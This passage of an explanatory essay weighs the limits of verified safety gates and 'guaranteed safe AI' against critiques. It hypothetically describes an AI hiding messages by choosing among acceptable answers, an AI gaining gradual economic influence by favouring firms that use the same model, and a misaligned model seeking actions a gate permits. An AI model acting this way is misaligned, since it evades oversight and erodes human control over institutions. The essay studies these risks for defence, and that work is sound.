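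A gate can miss harmful knowledge or code delivered as permitted output. Suppose a policy lets an agent answer questions from the public, and one answer would help somebody build a weapon. The gate can inspect the whole answer, but the harm depends on what the reader does with it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against "harmful" advice would need a very detailed model of the world. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Moon and Varshney's guarantee does not cover truthfulness or deception.

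Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling unpredictable people by listing everything they might do and requiring safety in every case. This works for a pedestrian, who can only move so fast. But if the list for someone reading the model's answers includes every possible use of a piece of chemistry, the gate has to block nearly all chemistry. In practice, the deployer has to rely on a judge that sometimes misses dangerous answers, and nobody can take back an answer once a reader has copied it.

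Code is a partial exception. A firm that asks for a program to run on its own computers can demand a proof that the program does what the specification requires and nothing else. Such a proof doesn't help when the user plans to attack somebody with the program.

A model could also hide a message in an answer that looks harmless. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to critics of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, proposes accepting an answer only if it is provably the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, it could convey about ten bits by choosing among them. A letter can be worded in so many acceptable ways that the model could hide a long message in it.

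A model could gain influence slowly through lawful steps. Suppose thousands of firms let copies of one model choose their suppliers, screen job applicants and draft their plans, and each copy slightly favours firms that rely on the same model. Every contract is lawful and passes every gate, but after some years the model's preferences determine a large share of economic activity.

None of the gates can detect this, because each monitors one firm's actions and no single contract takes the model's influence too far. There is plenty of time to respond, but the fallback gets worse over time. A firm that has dismissed its buyers and bookkeepers can't easily return to working without the agent, so in Simplex's terms the recoverable region shrinks while the system runs. One concern in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government research programme, is whether institutions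 can absorb AI without losing "the channels through which humans currently keep those institutions broadly aligned".

Regulators could limit the share of a market's decisions that one model may make, and firms could practise working without their agents. Both measures might help, but they address influence only indirectly, and a capable model could look for ways to gain influence that they don't cover. A gate at one firm couldn't enforce the limit on a model's share of decisions, because that requires information about the whole market.

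A gate can make the worst permitted outcome small for the dam and the list of known pathogens, but that outcome stays large for harmful answers and slow influence, so safety there depends mostly on what the model chooses to do.

### Guarantees about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees well beyond dams and lists of pathogens. Their plan, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails. The water tank's shield is a small example, with the description of the tank as the world model.

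Like Anderson, Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing too weak a basis for confidence in dangerous systems. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

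A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, this comes to only 37%. The formula has the same form as the one for a judge's misses over a long run, so small error rates compound in the same way.

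Critics consider the world model the hard part. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson makes the objection in more detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal methods to show that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson also observes that engineers' models of bridges give estimates of failure, not proofs, so the history of bridges may support careful estimation more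 than it supports guarantees.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful even if it can't predict the exact temperature. If the real system starts to depart from the model, a monitor can switch to a backup controller, as in Simplex. The AI's controller then needs to be checked only a couple of steps ahead, to ensure the backup could still recover. The paper also points out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can examine them.

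DNA screening is a good test of this disagreement. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating years in the life of a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *In response to critiques* replies that this precision is unnecessary, because to rule out infection it would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair would let the virus in. This check would treat every sequence that might enter a cell as dangerous, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.

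The reply is convincing about precision, because a safety check only has to avoid calling something safe when it isn't. But it covers only one kind of harm, and Dickson had already mentioned another, in which somebody inserts a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Even according to the reply, the full scheme is too hard for present capabilities. Somebody would have to list every way a sequence can do harm, which is the same difficulty as writing a complete policy.

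Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan to take control would need to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. But the predictions might exist only inside the AI's network, where nobody can inspect them. A verifier needs a world model that people can check without trusting the system that produced it.

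The two sides disagree less about scope than the exchange suggests. *In response to critiques* accepts that the approach is unsuited to chatbots, because language is too open, and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and software, where many narrow guarantees could together make it harder for any rogue AI or person to cause havoc. This is a good argument for protecting the likely targets, but such protection provides much less assurance than a guarantee about the agent would.

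The British programme has moved in the same direction. In its first plan, from 2024, it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for proofs. ARIA (2025), the agency that runs the programme, explained that it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the training was meant to develop.

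Making proofs easier to produce should remove some of the practical objections to verified gates. It will also make the specification a larger share of what people have to trust, as Ammann acknowledges, because people still have to decide what is worth proving even when AI systems can search for the proofs.

### One layer among several

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and has more than 100 expert authors, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It finds that current safeguards do not reliably prevent harm and that there is little evidence of how well they work in real conditions, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The report therefore recommends defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one may work when another fails. Help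 Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and tracking after release as examples. A gate on an agent's actions would be a further layer.

A second layer of protection, like a second judge, adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Training and a gate may fail roughly independently when a model makes honest mistakes. But if training has produced a capable model with wrong aims, the model will look for actions that the gate permits or can't recognise, so the gate is much more likely to fail when it matters most.

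A gate also protects only against agents whose owners have installed one. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse is harder to prevent with open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Somebody who wants an agent to attack a dam will not run it behind a control plane. The expert report that IISD summarizes calls for stronger critical infrastructure, and a shield at the dam would work against that agent too.
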